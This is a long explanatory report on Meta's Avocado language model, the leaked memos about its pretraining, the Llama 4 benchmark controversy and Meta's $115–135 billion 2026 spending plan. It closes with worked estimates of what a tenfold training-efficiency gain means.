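# Meta's Avocado model and its $115–135 billion spending plan for 2026

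## What was reported in February 2026

Avocado was Meta's internal codename for a large language model it built in the second half of 2025. Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and they are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It was the first model from a new research unit on which, according to Fortune (2026), Meta had spent billions of dollars.

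Two months before that release, on 4 February, the subscription technology news site The Information reported on two internal Meta memos. According to the memos, Avocado had completed its main training phase, outperformed the best freely available models at the same stage, and used computing power far more efficiently than Meta's earlier models. A week earlier, Meta had told investors to expect capital expenditures of $115–135 billion in 2026. Capital expenditures are spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers.

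The quality claims, efficiency figures and spending forecast came from three separate documents. Megan Fu, a product manager at Meta Superintelligence Labs (the new unit), made the quality claims in a memo of 20 January 2026. The efficiency figures come from a different memo, written in mid-December 2025. Meta itself published the spending forecast on 28 January, in its results for the last quarter of 2025. Readers of second-hand accounts could easily take all this for one announcement. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, one of the fuller summaries, reads as if a single memo contained both the quality claims and the efficiency figures, and it mentions the spending forecast a few lines later.

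The forecast is the only one of these claims that readers can check at the original source. In those results, Meta (2026) gave the range for the whole company, not for one model, and attributed the increase to both Meta Superintelligence Labs and the "core business", which is chiefly advertising. Capital expenditures were $72.22 billion in 2025, so the range meant a rise of 59 to 87 percent. The Decoder's figure of about 73 percent is based on the midpoint.

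The forecast was also not a response to good news about Avocado, if Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, remembers the order of events correctly. In an October 2026 interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Muse Wonder*, he recalled that at the end of 2025 he and his colleagues were excited about progress but had not yet seen the models when they decided to commit "like $100 billion, $200 billion". He was speaking loosely, over a drink, but his account is hard to reconcile with the view that the memos explain the budget.

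### How a language model is made

The January memo describes a model that was only partly made, and its claims are hard to judge without knowing which part.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them. The procedure takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. At first the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase of training. In it, a computer runs the model on text from the collection, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

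The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 2.3 if it was one tenth. Engineers average this error over a large amount of text and track its fall during training. Much of what people want from a model comes as a by-product of learning to predict text. Knowing some facts helps a model predict the next word of an encyclopedia entry, and knowing some Portuguese helps it predict the next word of a Portuguese newspaper. Many models also learn from pictures in this phase. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information about Meta's Llama 4 models, reports that they did.

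Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If asked for the capital of Australia, it may answer, or it may continue with more quiz questions, since lists of them are common on the web. Researchers can still test it by putting several solved examples before an unsolved one, so that the natural continuation is an answer, or by checking to which of four given answers the model assigns the highest probability.

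Post-training turns the base model into something a person can use. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta first put Llama 4 through an intermediate phase so that it could handle much longer documents. Meta then lightly fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, and followed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Finally, it lightly trained the model on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. Post-training shapes a model's manner as well as its skill. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, calls it a subtle art and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are the best at it.

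The last step is release. The developer can publish the model's parameters (or "weights"), so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, or keep them and offer the model only as a service. Meta had built its reputation among developers on its open-weight Llama models. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Avocado might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it.

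### What the two memos claimed

Fu's memo called Avocado Meta's most capable pretrained base model to date. (An English version of the story by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn uses "most powerful", probably because the phrase was translated into Chinese and back.) On its own, this is a modest claim, because Avocado only had to beat a Llama 4 base model, and Llama 4 had disappointed nearly everyone.

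Fu also made a stronger claim, that Avocado outperformed the leading open base models. This compares pretrained models at the same stage of training, but it leaves out the companies Meta most wanted to catch, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the base models behind their leading products.

The claim in the memo that drew most attention was that Avocado, even without post-training, could compete with leading post-trained models in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual performance. This may well have been a good sign, but a model gets most of its knowledge and languages from pretraining, so these are the areas where a base model is at the least disadvantage. The list omitted long chains of reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, which depend heavily on post-training and were where the leading companies were competing hardest by early 2026. The claim was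 also weaker than the one about open models, which the memo said Avocado beat.

According to the December memo, Avocado is ten times as compute-efficient as Maverick, a mid-sized Llama 4 model, on text tasks, and more than a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. This means roughly that it reaches the same performance with a tenth or a hundredth of the computation, though the figures depend heavily on how one measures efficiency. The Decoder reports that Meta attributes the gains to better training data, improvements to the technical foundation and changes to the training method. It omits the memo's restriction to text tasks, which matters because Avocado also handles images.

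According to Williams, pretraining was finished by the end of December, but no public information shows exactly when. If the run ended only in the second half of the month, whoever wrote the December memo was relying on an unfinished model or on smaller trial runs.

Meta has never published either memo. Everything known about them comes from The Information's reporters and from articles summarising their report, including Wallstreetcn's *Meta's next-generation AI model Avocado has completed pre-training* (2026), which gives the date of Fu's memo. Wallstreetcn pointed out that nobody outside Meta could check the model's performance before a release, and that Meta had not announced a release date or said whether the model would be open. Neither Wallstreetcn nor The Decoder gives any scores or names the tests, the open models that Avocado beat, or the finished models it could compete with.

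Fu was writing for colleagues, some of whom could try the model themselves, which is a reason to expect her statements to be true in some sense. But she was also announcing her own lab's work, and product managers seldom dwell on failed tests in such announcements. The memos are decent evidence that people inside Meta were pleased with Avocado, but much weaker evidence of how it compared with its rivals, and Meta's record on this kind of comparison was poor.

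### Llama 4 and the ranking

In the spring of 2024, developers and independent reviewers praised Llama 3, Meta's open model. Its successor had problems from early on. Huang reported in The Information (*Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups*) that Meta had delayed Llama 4 at least twice and might do so again.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model whose outputs helped train the other two. Meta said that Maverick outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests. Users who downloaded the models were baffled. Williams quotes a Reddit commenter who was "astonished how bad it is" and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who found the models mediocre or worse on almost every independent test.

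Part of the explanation was a public ranking called LMArena. Visitors to its site type in a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and these votes determine the ranking. Meta had entered a different version of Maverick from the one it released to the public. In fine print quoted in The Verge's report, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, Meta described it as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality", a quality that people voting on chat answers tend to like.

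LMArena objected within two days. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customized for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, changed its rules and added the public version of Maverick to the ranking. AINews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

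Meta had a partial defence. A spokesperson said that the company experiments with all types of custom variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". But there was no notice that the scores belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

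The matter came up again in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him from the interview as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes further than the LMArena affair, which concerned one model on one ranking. But LeCun was not on the Llama 4 team and had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be partly second-hand.

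By the summer of 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis was calling Behemoth an "epic fail", and in April 2026 Williams noted that Meta had still not released it. The more impressive of the two efficiency figures in the December memo is therefore relative to a model that outsiders have never been able to test and that Meta evidently thought not worth releasing.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that he was putting Meta among the labs whose statements about their own models nobody should trust. Ten months later, the Avocado memos again made claims about a Meta model, and this time outsiders could not download the model to check them.

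### The Scale AI deal and the new lab

LeCun told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, that Zuckerberg was "really upset" about Llama 4, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a startup that prepares and labels training data, in June 2025. It received 49 percent of the company, at a valuation SemiAnalysis puts at about $30 billion. Williams describes the purchase as a way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28.

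On 30 June, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). According to *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*, it included all of the company's existing AI teams, among them the product teams and the long-standing research lab FAIR, as well as a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang led the new lab, known as TBD Lab, himself.

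Meta then hired on a scale that made news. Williams cites a New York Times report that Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million, $100 million of it in the first year. OpenAI lost several people, and its chief of research told staff it felt as though someone had broken into their home. Williams writes that by August Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers and begun work on Avocado. In October it laid off 600 people from its older AI units. The team that finished pretraining in December had therefore existed for only about half a year. That makes the result more impressive if the memos are right, but it also means the team had no earlier release to judge it against.

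LeCun had already left Meta. On 11 November, Smith (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that he had told colleagues he would leave to start a company. He is one of the best-known scientists in the field and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and he had been at Meta for more than a decade. In the January interview, he called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" and said Wang had no experience of how research is done, but granted that Wang learns fast and knows what he doesn't know. He also predicted that more people would leave.

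He attributes his departure only partly to the consequences of Llama 4, though news accounts often list it among them. His disagreement with Meta was mainly about what to build. He considers large language models a "dead end" in the pursuit of superintelligence and described the new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". His own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, works on systems that use video and spatial data to learn how the physical world behaves. Later that month he repeated the warning to The New York Times, this time about the whole industry, in an interview that NYU (2026) summarises. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* covers a later talk in which he said he left because the new lab had drawn FAIR into its short-term objectives and there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish.

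LeCun's criticism of language models is less relevant to Avocado than it might seem, because he accepts that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some programming. Someone who thinks language models will stop short of human-level intelligence can still expect Meta to build a good one. His remarks about Wang's inexperience and about people leaving are more relevant, since they concern whether this team could build one.

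### What Bosworth and Zuckerberg said in January

Meta's executives spoke publicly about the new models twice in the two weeks before The Information's report. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, spoke first, at a press briefing in Davos on 21 January, the day after the date on Fu's memo. He said the new lab had delivered its first important models internally that month and that they were "very good". Dastin (2026), in *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*, notes that Bosworth did not say which models he meant. He probably meant Avocado and Mango, a model for images and video that Meta was developing alongside it.

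Bosworth said the team was not quite six months into the work and the technology was unfinished. Speaking of AI development in general, he said that a "tremendous amount of work" remains after pretraining before a model is usable internally or by consumers. This closely fits Fu's memo. Shorter versions of the story, such as "Meta's new model beats the competition", tend to omit this caveat.

On the 28 January investor call that accompanied the spending forecast, Zuckerberg said, "I expect our first models will be good," but added that the rapid trajectory they would show mattered more (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). He expected Meta to "steadily push the frontier" over the year with further releases. Goldman (2026), in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*, put these remarks in the context of a year in which Meta had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

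Analysts on the call tried to get more from Zuckerberg than the word "good". Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked for detail on the lab's progress and on its path that year to a frontier model, one that matches the best in the world. Zuckerberg answered that he had little to add. He praised the team as the most talent-dense research effort in the industry and said that some of the early indicators looked positive. He gave no test results, named no rival that the first models would match, and did not mention the efficiency gains, although the memo reporting them had been written six weeks earlier.

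The Decoder wrote that Zuckerberg had echoed Bosworth's view that the models were very good but still needed a lot of post-training. In the transcript, Zuckerberg doesn't mention post-training or go as far as calling the models "very good". Companies have reason to promise investors less than they tell their own staff, since a failed forecast can lead to a lawsuit, so his caution doesn't show that he doubted the memos. When another analyst, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein, asked how long new products would take to catch on, Zuckerberg said some would need a few attempts, but he expected "some successes by the end of the year".

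## The arguments that Meta is recovering and the arguments for doubt

Opinions of the memos and the budget did not always match, since a reader could believe the memos and still think the budget reckless. Zuckerberg, Wang and SemiAnalysis argued that Meta was building a lab that could catch the leaders. Sceptics of the model saw little reason to trust the memos, while sceptics of the spending asked what Meta would sell. Analysts at Morningstar, an investment research firm, thought advertising would justify much of the money whether or not Meta led in models. The argument over spending intensified in October 2025, when Meta told investors to expect much higher costs, and continued a year later.

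### Rebuilding the lab

Wang had sketched the plan before he joined Meta. In April 2025, shortly after the release of Llama 4, Zuckerberg called him for advice, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports its main principles, as Zuckerberg remembers them, that a lab doesn't need many people, because "talent density" is what matters, and that its owner must be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was willing to do so, and said Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4".

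Nine months later he told investors that Meta had "rebuilt the foundations" of its AI programme. Those who believed him saw the December memo as the first sign that the rebuilding had worked, and the budget as the natural next step, because gains in efficiency and computing power multiply each other. If a new recipe gets ten times as much out of each unit of computation, and the lab then has, say, five times as many units, it can train as if it had fifty times the computation under the old recipe. On this reasoning, an efficient recipe is a reason to buy more data centres, since each one does more.

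SemiAnalysis made the fullest case for Meta in July 2026. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that a frontier model needs data, talent and compute, and that Meta is the only big data-centre owner or young lab on track to be world class at all three. They call the Llama 4 release "disastrous" and concede that Muse Spark trailed the best open models on most benchmarks. But they think what matters is "the slope, not the intercept", meaning how fast Meta improves rather than where it started.

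On compute, they argue that Instagram's advertising brings in enough money to buy a great many chips, that Zuckerberg is willing to spend more cash than the business generates, and that no outside customers compete with his researchers for the machines. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though a good part of it will run recommendations and advertising. Even counting only the sites they assign to the new lab, they expect its training compute to be comparable to OpenAI's and to Anthropic's through 2027.

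The argument about data is less familiar. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that resemble real work, are hard enough to teach the model something, and come with a way to check the answer. According to Kan and colleagues, the leading labs pay $5,000 or more for one decent coding task. Meta has begun recording its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements, which gives it examples of real office work. In late May it also assigned about 3,000 engineers to making training tasks full time. For comparison, the data company Mercor logged expert hours in the second quarter equal to about 4,800 full-time workers. After employees objected to the tracking, Meta tightened its privacy protections and let them pause the recording for half an hour.

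None of this was part of the case in February. The memos were about pretraining, while the 3,000 engineers work on post-training, so SemiAnalysis could be right about Meta's prospects even if the memos were exaggerated.

Kan and colleagues also say they would change their minds if Meta signed a long-term deal to sell computing power that it could not take back, if the task-making group ended, or if top researchers left. They write that any one of these could amount to a death sentence for the lab. One of three people Meta hired from OpenAI's computing team in April had already quit over the culture of the infrastructure organisation.

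The argument that Meta was improving quickly rested on a comparison of only two models. In February 2026 the new team had one model, still unreleased, and the comparison was with Llama 4, which was unusually weak and had been built by a different organisation. Any competent lab would have made a large first improvement from that starting point. Meta also had to improve faster than OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still buying chips and refining their own training methods.

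### Building before anyone knows how much is needed

On 29 October 2025, Zuckerberg told analysts why he wanted Meta to spend early (*Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). He said some people expect superintelligence, AI that outthinks humans, within a few years, while others expect it in five or seven years or longer. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for the most optimistic cases.

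He then described what would happen if those cases were wrong. Facebook, Instagram and the advertising business were already "compute-starved", he said, so they could use a very large amount of spare capacity at a profit. Outsiders asked Meta almost every week for computing power or access to models, and it could start selling to them. In the worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would take "some loss and depreciation", slow construction and grow into the capacity it had.

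The argument rests on unequal costs, and some algebra shows how much depends on the inequality. Let p be the chance that Meta will need the capacity early, L the loss from not having it in that case, and W the waste from having it too soon in the other. Building early is the better bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × W.

If L is nine times W, any chance above one in ten is enough. Zuckerberg therefore doesn't need to think superintelligence is close, only that being late would be far worse than overbuilding. He does seem to think so. Fortune (2025) quoted him in September as saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". In an earlier interview, Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he said that a bubble would be expensive but not necessarily the end of the world.

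But nobody can estimate L, and a large enough L justifies any budget. W is easier to discuss and may be bigger than he allowed. Servers age even when idle, and next year's chips do more for the same money. Renting out the surplus would also fail when Meta most needed it, because a slump in demand for AI would leave other companies with idle chips too. Advertising is a more reliable use for the surplus, though each extra server there probably adds less than the one before.

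Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said the company was preparing data-centre sites in stages so that it could add capacity quickly later, and signing partnerships that gave it "option value" for 2027 and 2028. To the extent that Meta buys land and power first and adds servers only when it needs them, it commits less money early on than the headline figures suggest.

In private, Li seems to have been more worried than this. Wang recalls that at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025 she took him aside many times to tell him that the model had to work. If it didn't, she said in his telling, "It's going to be very, very bad in financial terms." Witman quotes the exchange from the October 2026 podcast. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*, quotes Wang from the same conversation on committing such sums long before there is proof: "It's like the opposite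 of Lean Startup." (Lean Startup is a method in which a company tests a cheap version of its product before spending much.)

Li's warning is hard to reconcile with the fallbacks that Zuckerberg had listed for analysts about two months earlier. If advertising could have absorbed the surplus, a bad model would have been an embarrassment but not a financial disaster. Wang may have made the story more dramatic, since he told it on the day Meta launched Muse Wonder, its first model that it calls frontier-class, when a narrow escape made a good anecdote. Still, his account suggests that Meta's finance chief thought the return depended heavily on the model.

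### Doubts about the model

LeCun questioned Wang's experience, Mowshowitz had stopped trusting Meta's statements about its own models, and Wallstreetcn pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the new ones. None of them wrote a full rebuttal of the memos, but together their points make a good argument against them, even if nobody at Meta lied.

One reason for doubt is that Fu could choose which tests and open models to mention. A lab that runs dozens of tests will nearly always have some good results to report.

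Another problem with the tenfold efficiency gain is that Maverick was a poor model to measure against. If a well-run rival could have matched Maverick in 2025 with a quarter of the computation, Avocado would be only two and a half times as efficient as the rival's old recipe, which the rival has since had time to improve. The quarter is an invented figure, but at any ratio a weak baseline inflates the gain without bringing Meta any closer to its competitors.

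Meta's record with Llama 4 is another reason for doubt. Defenders of the new lab can answer that Zuckerberg had since replaced the people responsible. That is a fair point, but the new team was under more pressure than the old one, and people who have heard repeatedly that a model "has to work" are less likely to judge impartially whether it does.

There were also reasons to expect a decent model apart from the memos. In January 2026, before The Information's report, Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar called Meta's existing language models "pretty mediocre" but predicted that Avocado would be "in punching distance of some of the top models". He explains in Morningstar's *Meta stock has struggled amid AI spending concerns. Is it a buy?* that Meta could build on research other labs had already done. This is a sensible reason to expect Meta to get close to the top models, but a weaker reason to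 expect it to get ahead, since published research is open to everybody.

The suspicion continued after Avocado. When Muse Wonder came out in October, some users called it "benchmaxxed", meaning tuned to score well on tests, after it failed at tasks such as drawing a lava lamp. Wang replied that his team had aimed at real tasks for real people, not showy demonstrations, according to a Chinese-language article on 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

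### Doubts about the spending

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent out the machines in their data centres to other companies. If their own AI products disappoint, a bank or a rival lab may still pay for the capacity. Meta had no such business when it announced its plans for 2026, so its own products had to earn back everything it spent. Khan told Morningstar that investors were worried because Meta was spending as much as the others but "they actually don't have the primary monetization arm".

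Investors had also seen Zuckerberg spend like this before. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, has lost billions, and Khan thought people would have been less negative about the AI plans if they hadn't remembered those losses. He spoke of a "capital inferno". Reuters' *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* reports that the shares fell 8 percent in after-hours trading on the October 2025 results, and quotes Jesse Cohen of Investing.com on the tension between the building programme and "investor expectations for near-term returns". Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) attributes the fall to concern that the investments won't pay off. Newsday noted that analysts were calmer than shareholders.

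On the October call, Zuckerberg said little to answer doubts about profits from Meta's AI products. When Justin Post of Bank of America asked about profit margins on new AI products, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know. Mark Mahaney of Evercore ISI asked whether it was clear how Meta AI, the company's assistant, would make money. Zuckerberg answered that people used it more as the models improved, then talked about engagement and advertising, Meta's existing business.

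In July 2025, Fortune (2025) called Zuckerberg's mission for superintelligence "strangely small" beside those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and suggested that he just wanted people to make better Reels, Instagram's short videos. This may be a fair criticism of his vision, but it is a weaker argument against the investment, because Reels earns a great deal of money and a more ambitious goal, such as curing all disease, may not.

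SemiAnalysis considers Meta's lack of a cloud business a strength, because Google's researchers have to share chips with paying customers and Meta's don't. Without cloud customers, Meta has more computing power for training, which helps if the lab succeeds, but fewer ways to recover the cost if it fails.

Meta has since moved to change this. Wallace writes that Bloomberg reported plans in July 2026 for a business selling AI computing power, and that Zuckerberg confirmed them some weeks later. A second source of income was welcome to anyone worried about the return on Meta's spending. But Morningstar's *What Meta's Potential Pivot May Signal About AI Spending* says the sales may have been a sign of excess capacity across the industry, and that Meta has "a long way to go" to match the established cloud companies. Morningstar's analysts thought Meta was more likely selling a short-term surplus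 until it could use the machines itself. The plan is also in some tension with the case for the lab, because SemiAnalysis would read the long contracts that would most reassure worried shareholders as a sign that Meta was giving up.

After Muse Wonder, investors still wanted clarity on how Meta's spending would turn into returns, according to a note Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote just before the October 2026 results. Zuckerberg said with the results, "Our investments are paying off." Gerut (2026) includes both statements in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

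### The advertising argument

Morningstar's analysts thought much of this worry failed to account for where the money was coming from. Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by the average price per ad. Better recommendations keep people in the apps longer, so Meta can show more ads. Better targeting makes an ad more likely to produce a sale, so advertisers pay more for it. Emarketer analyst Jeremy Goldman, quoted by Reuters in October 2025, said Meta had "quietly turned AI into margin" while others pitched moonshots.

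Responding to the $115–135 billion forecast, Morningstar called recent gains in clicks and conversions marginal but thought they could bring in substantial revenue at Meta's scale (Morningstar's *Meta earnings*). One percent of the $58.1 billion that Meta earned from ads in the last quarter of 2025 is nearly $600 million. Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $850 a share, the same as in October. It made no change after the first quarter either, when Meta raised the spending forecast, and advised investors to "let Zuckerberg and his team cook" (Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Meta Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*). By the summer, it thought that using the computing power for advertising and selling any surplus would both create value (Morningstar's *Meta earnings* note on the second quarter).

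On this view Meta still needs its own language model, though it need not be the best one. Khan argues that Meta should not depend on another company's model. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users block apps from tracking them, a change that Meta later said would cost it about $10 billion in 2022 alone. If Meta built its products on Google's Gemini, it would be exposed to the same kind of shock. Zuckerberg has also cited his experience with Apple's restrictions to argue for independence. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, from October 2025, adds that running someone else's model at Meta's scale would cost too much.

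The argument is strongest for spending on advertising, which was not the fastest-growing part of the budget. When Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked in October 2025 what return Meta expected on its capital expenditures, Li said that spending in 2026 would rise for the superintelligence lab, for AI in the core business and for things other than AI, but that the lab's needs were "growing the most" (Meta). Good returns on existing ad systems show that Meta can afford a mistake, but not that the next $50 billion, much of it for something else, will earn similar returns.

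Khan said in January that Morningstar would have to reconsider its estimate of Meta's value if Avocado turned out to be "also subpar". Some of the benefits to advertising also depend on language models, because Meta wants them to interpret videos, infer people's interests and eventually make entire campaigns for small businesses that can't hire an agency. A disappointing model would therefore weaken the advertising case too, though less than the case for the lab.

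### What would settle the disagreements

The tenfold efficiency gain may mostly reflect how wasteful Maverick was. If so, Meta had repaired a fault, and the argument that efficiency and computing power multiply each other loses its most impressive number. The separate claim that Avocado's base model beat the best open models is a useful test of the memos, because anyone can measure the open models.

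Zuckerberg and SemiAnalysis care most about whether the finished model caught up with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or at least whether its successors were closing the gap. Someone who wants only better advertising can be satisfied with a weaker model but should care more about what the money buys, since servers that can rank Instagram videos next month are a safer purchase than ones useful only for training the next large model. A sceptic of the spending could accept that Avocado was excellent and still ask how Meta would earn back well over $100 billion a year when advertising is its only large source of income.

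## What a tenfold gain in training efficiency means

According to the December 2025 memo, Avocado was ten times as efficient to train as Maverick and more than a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth, but outsiders could not see how Meta had calculated either figure. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the technical post that accompanied the model's release on 8 April, briefly explains the first figure. It repeats the comparison with Maverick, now as "over an order of magnitude less compute", but leaves out Behemoth, so the leaked memo is still the only source for the hundredfold figure.

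### How Meta measured the gain

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. Meta trained a series of small models with its new recipe (the combination of model design, training method and data) and recorded each model's performance and compute. It then fitted a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. Labs use scaling laws to predict how a recipe would perform with more compute than they have yet used on it. Meta picked a level of performance, used the curve to calculate how much compute the new recipe would need to reach it, and compared that with what Maverick had needed.

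Labs test training recipes on small models because a full-sized run costs too much to repeat for every idea. Microsoft AI (2026), for instance, describes a "scaling-focused framework" for the pretraining decisions behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model.

The curve usually has the form

L − E = k × C^(−α)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text (its "loss") and C is the training compute. E is a floor that no model can get below, since even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The constant k depends on the recipe, and α sets how fast the error falls as compute grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a longer formula, with one term for the error due to a model that is too small and another for the error due to too little data. The short formula follows if a lab divides its compute sensibly between size and data.

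A better recipe has a lower k. If α is the same for both recipes, the old one needs

G = (k_old / k_new)^(1/α)

times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error, whatever that error is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls G the compute efficiency gain. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.) On a graph with logarithmic scales the two recipes are parallel lines, and G is the horizontal distance between them.

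The text of Meta's post doesn't specify the size of the small models, the level of performance Meta chose, or whether Meta measured performance as prediction error or test scores.

### How much better a model gets

If Meta had spent as much compute on the new recipe as it spent on Maverick, a tenfold gain in efficiency would multiply the part of the error above the floor by 10^(−α). For α = 0.05, that factor is 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent.

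An α of 0.05 is fairly low. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 on small models after subtracting a floor of 1.9, and they cite another team's value of 0.154. Those values give falls of 19 and 30 percent, respectively.

If a model has an error of 2.4 and a floor of 1.9, it has 0.5 left to improve. The tenfold gain lowers that 0.5 to 0.45 if α is 0.05, or to 0.35 if α is 0.154, which brings the total error to 2.35 or 2.25. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from 9.1 percent to 9.6 or 10.5 percent. The same improvement was possible with the old recipe and ten times the compute.

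*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, gives figures for a newer recipe. Magic measures error per byte of text so that it can compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Its own latest recipe has an error of 0.770 at 10²² operations, 0.647 at 10²³ and 0.587 at 10²⁴. The first tenfold increase in operations lowers the error by 16 percent and the second by 9 percent.

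Small changes in error can still accompany noticeable changes in skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Within a family of models that share a recipe, a model's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training compute. The paper's central estimate is that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. That is close to the gap between the original GPT-4 from March 2023 (1.60) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97).

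The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold gain is worth roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. The estimate is rough because it comes from three Llama families of four models each. The families give estimates of six to ten months when taken separately. A lab a year or more behind would therefore still be behind after such a gain, unless it also used more compute than its rivals or did better in post-training.

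### How much compute Maverick and Behemoth took

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. This gives the standard estimate

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Maverick and Behemoth are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so only the active parameters count toward training compute. Meta's April 2025 announcement, also titled *The Llama 4 Herd*, gives Maverick 17 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, and Behemoth 288 billion out of nearly two trillion. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* puts Maverick's training data at about 22 trillion tokens. For Behemoth, the announcement gives only the size of the overall data mixture, which was more than 30 trillion tokens.

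| | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Training tokens | about 22 trillion | 30 trillion (assumed) |
| Estimated compute | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain according to the memo | 10 times | more than 100 times |
| Compute the new recipe would need for the same performance | 2.2 × 10²³ | less than 5.2 × 10²³ |

Maverick's reported training time also supports the estimate. According to the copy of Meta's model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Maverick's pretraining took 2.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Dividing 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by that total gives about 260 trillion operations per second for each chip. Meta reported 390 trillion for Behemoth's run, so the estimate is plausible and unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two.

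Behemoth's number is less certain because Meta was still training the model when it published the announcement. Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model, was trained on about 40 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on as many, its compute was a third higher.

Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 chips. At the speed Meta reported, Behemoth's full training run would take about seven weeks, and a run using a tenth of Maverick's compute would take five hours. The five-hour figure is not an estimate for Avocado, which Meta built to go well beyond Maverick. Outsiders can't calculate how much compute Avocado used, because Meta hasn't published the necessary figures. *Life After Llama* (2026), in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists the parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed.

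### Why the gain over Behemoth is so much larger

According to the memo, Avocado's efficiency advantage over Behemoth is at least ten times as large as its advantage over Maverick. The two advantages would be about equal if Maverick and Behemoth had followed the same recipe equally well. Meta used about 23 times as much compute on Behemoth as on Maverick, but the new recipe would need only about 2.3 times as much to get from Maverick's performance to Behemoth's. Either Behemoth made poor use of its compute or Maverick had help that its compute figure doesn't include.

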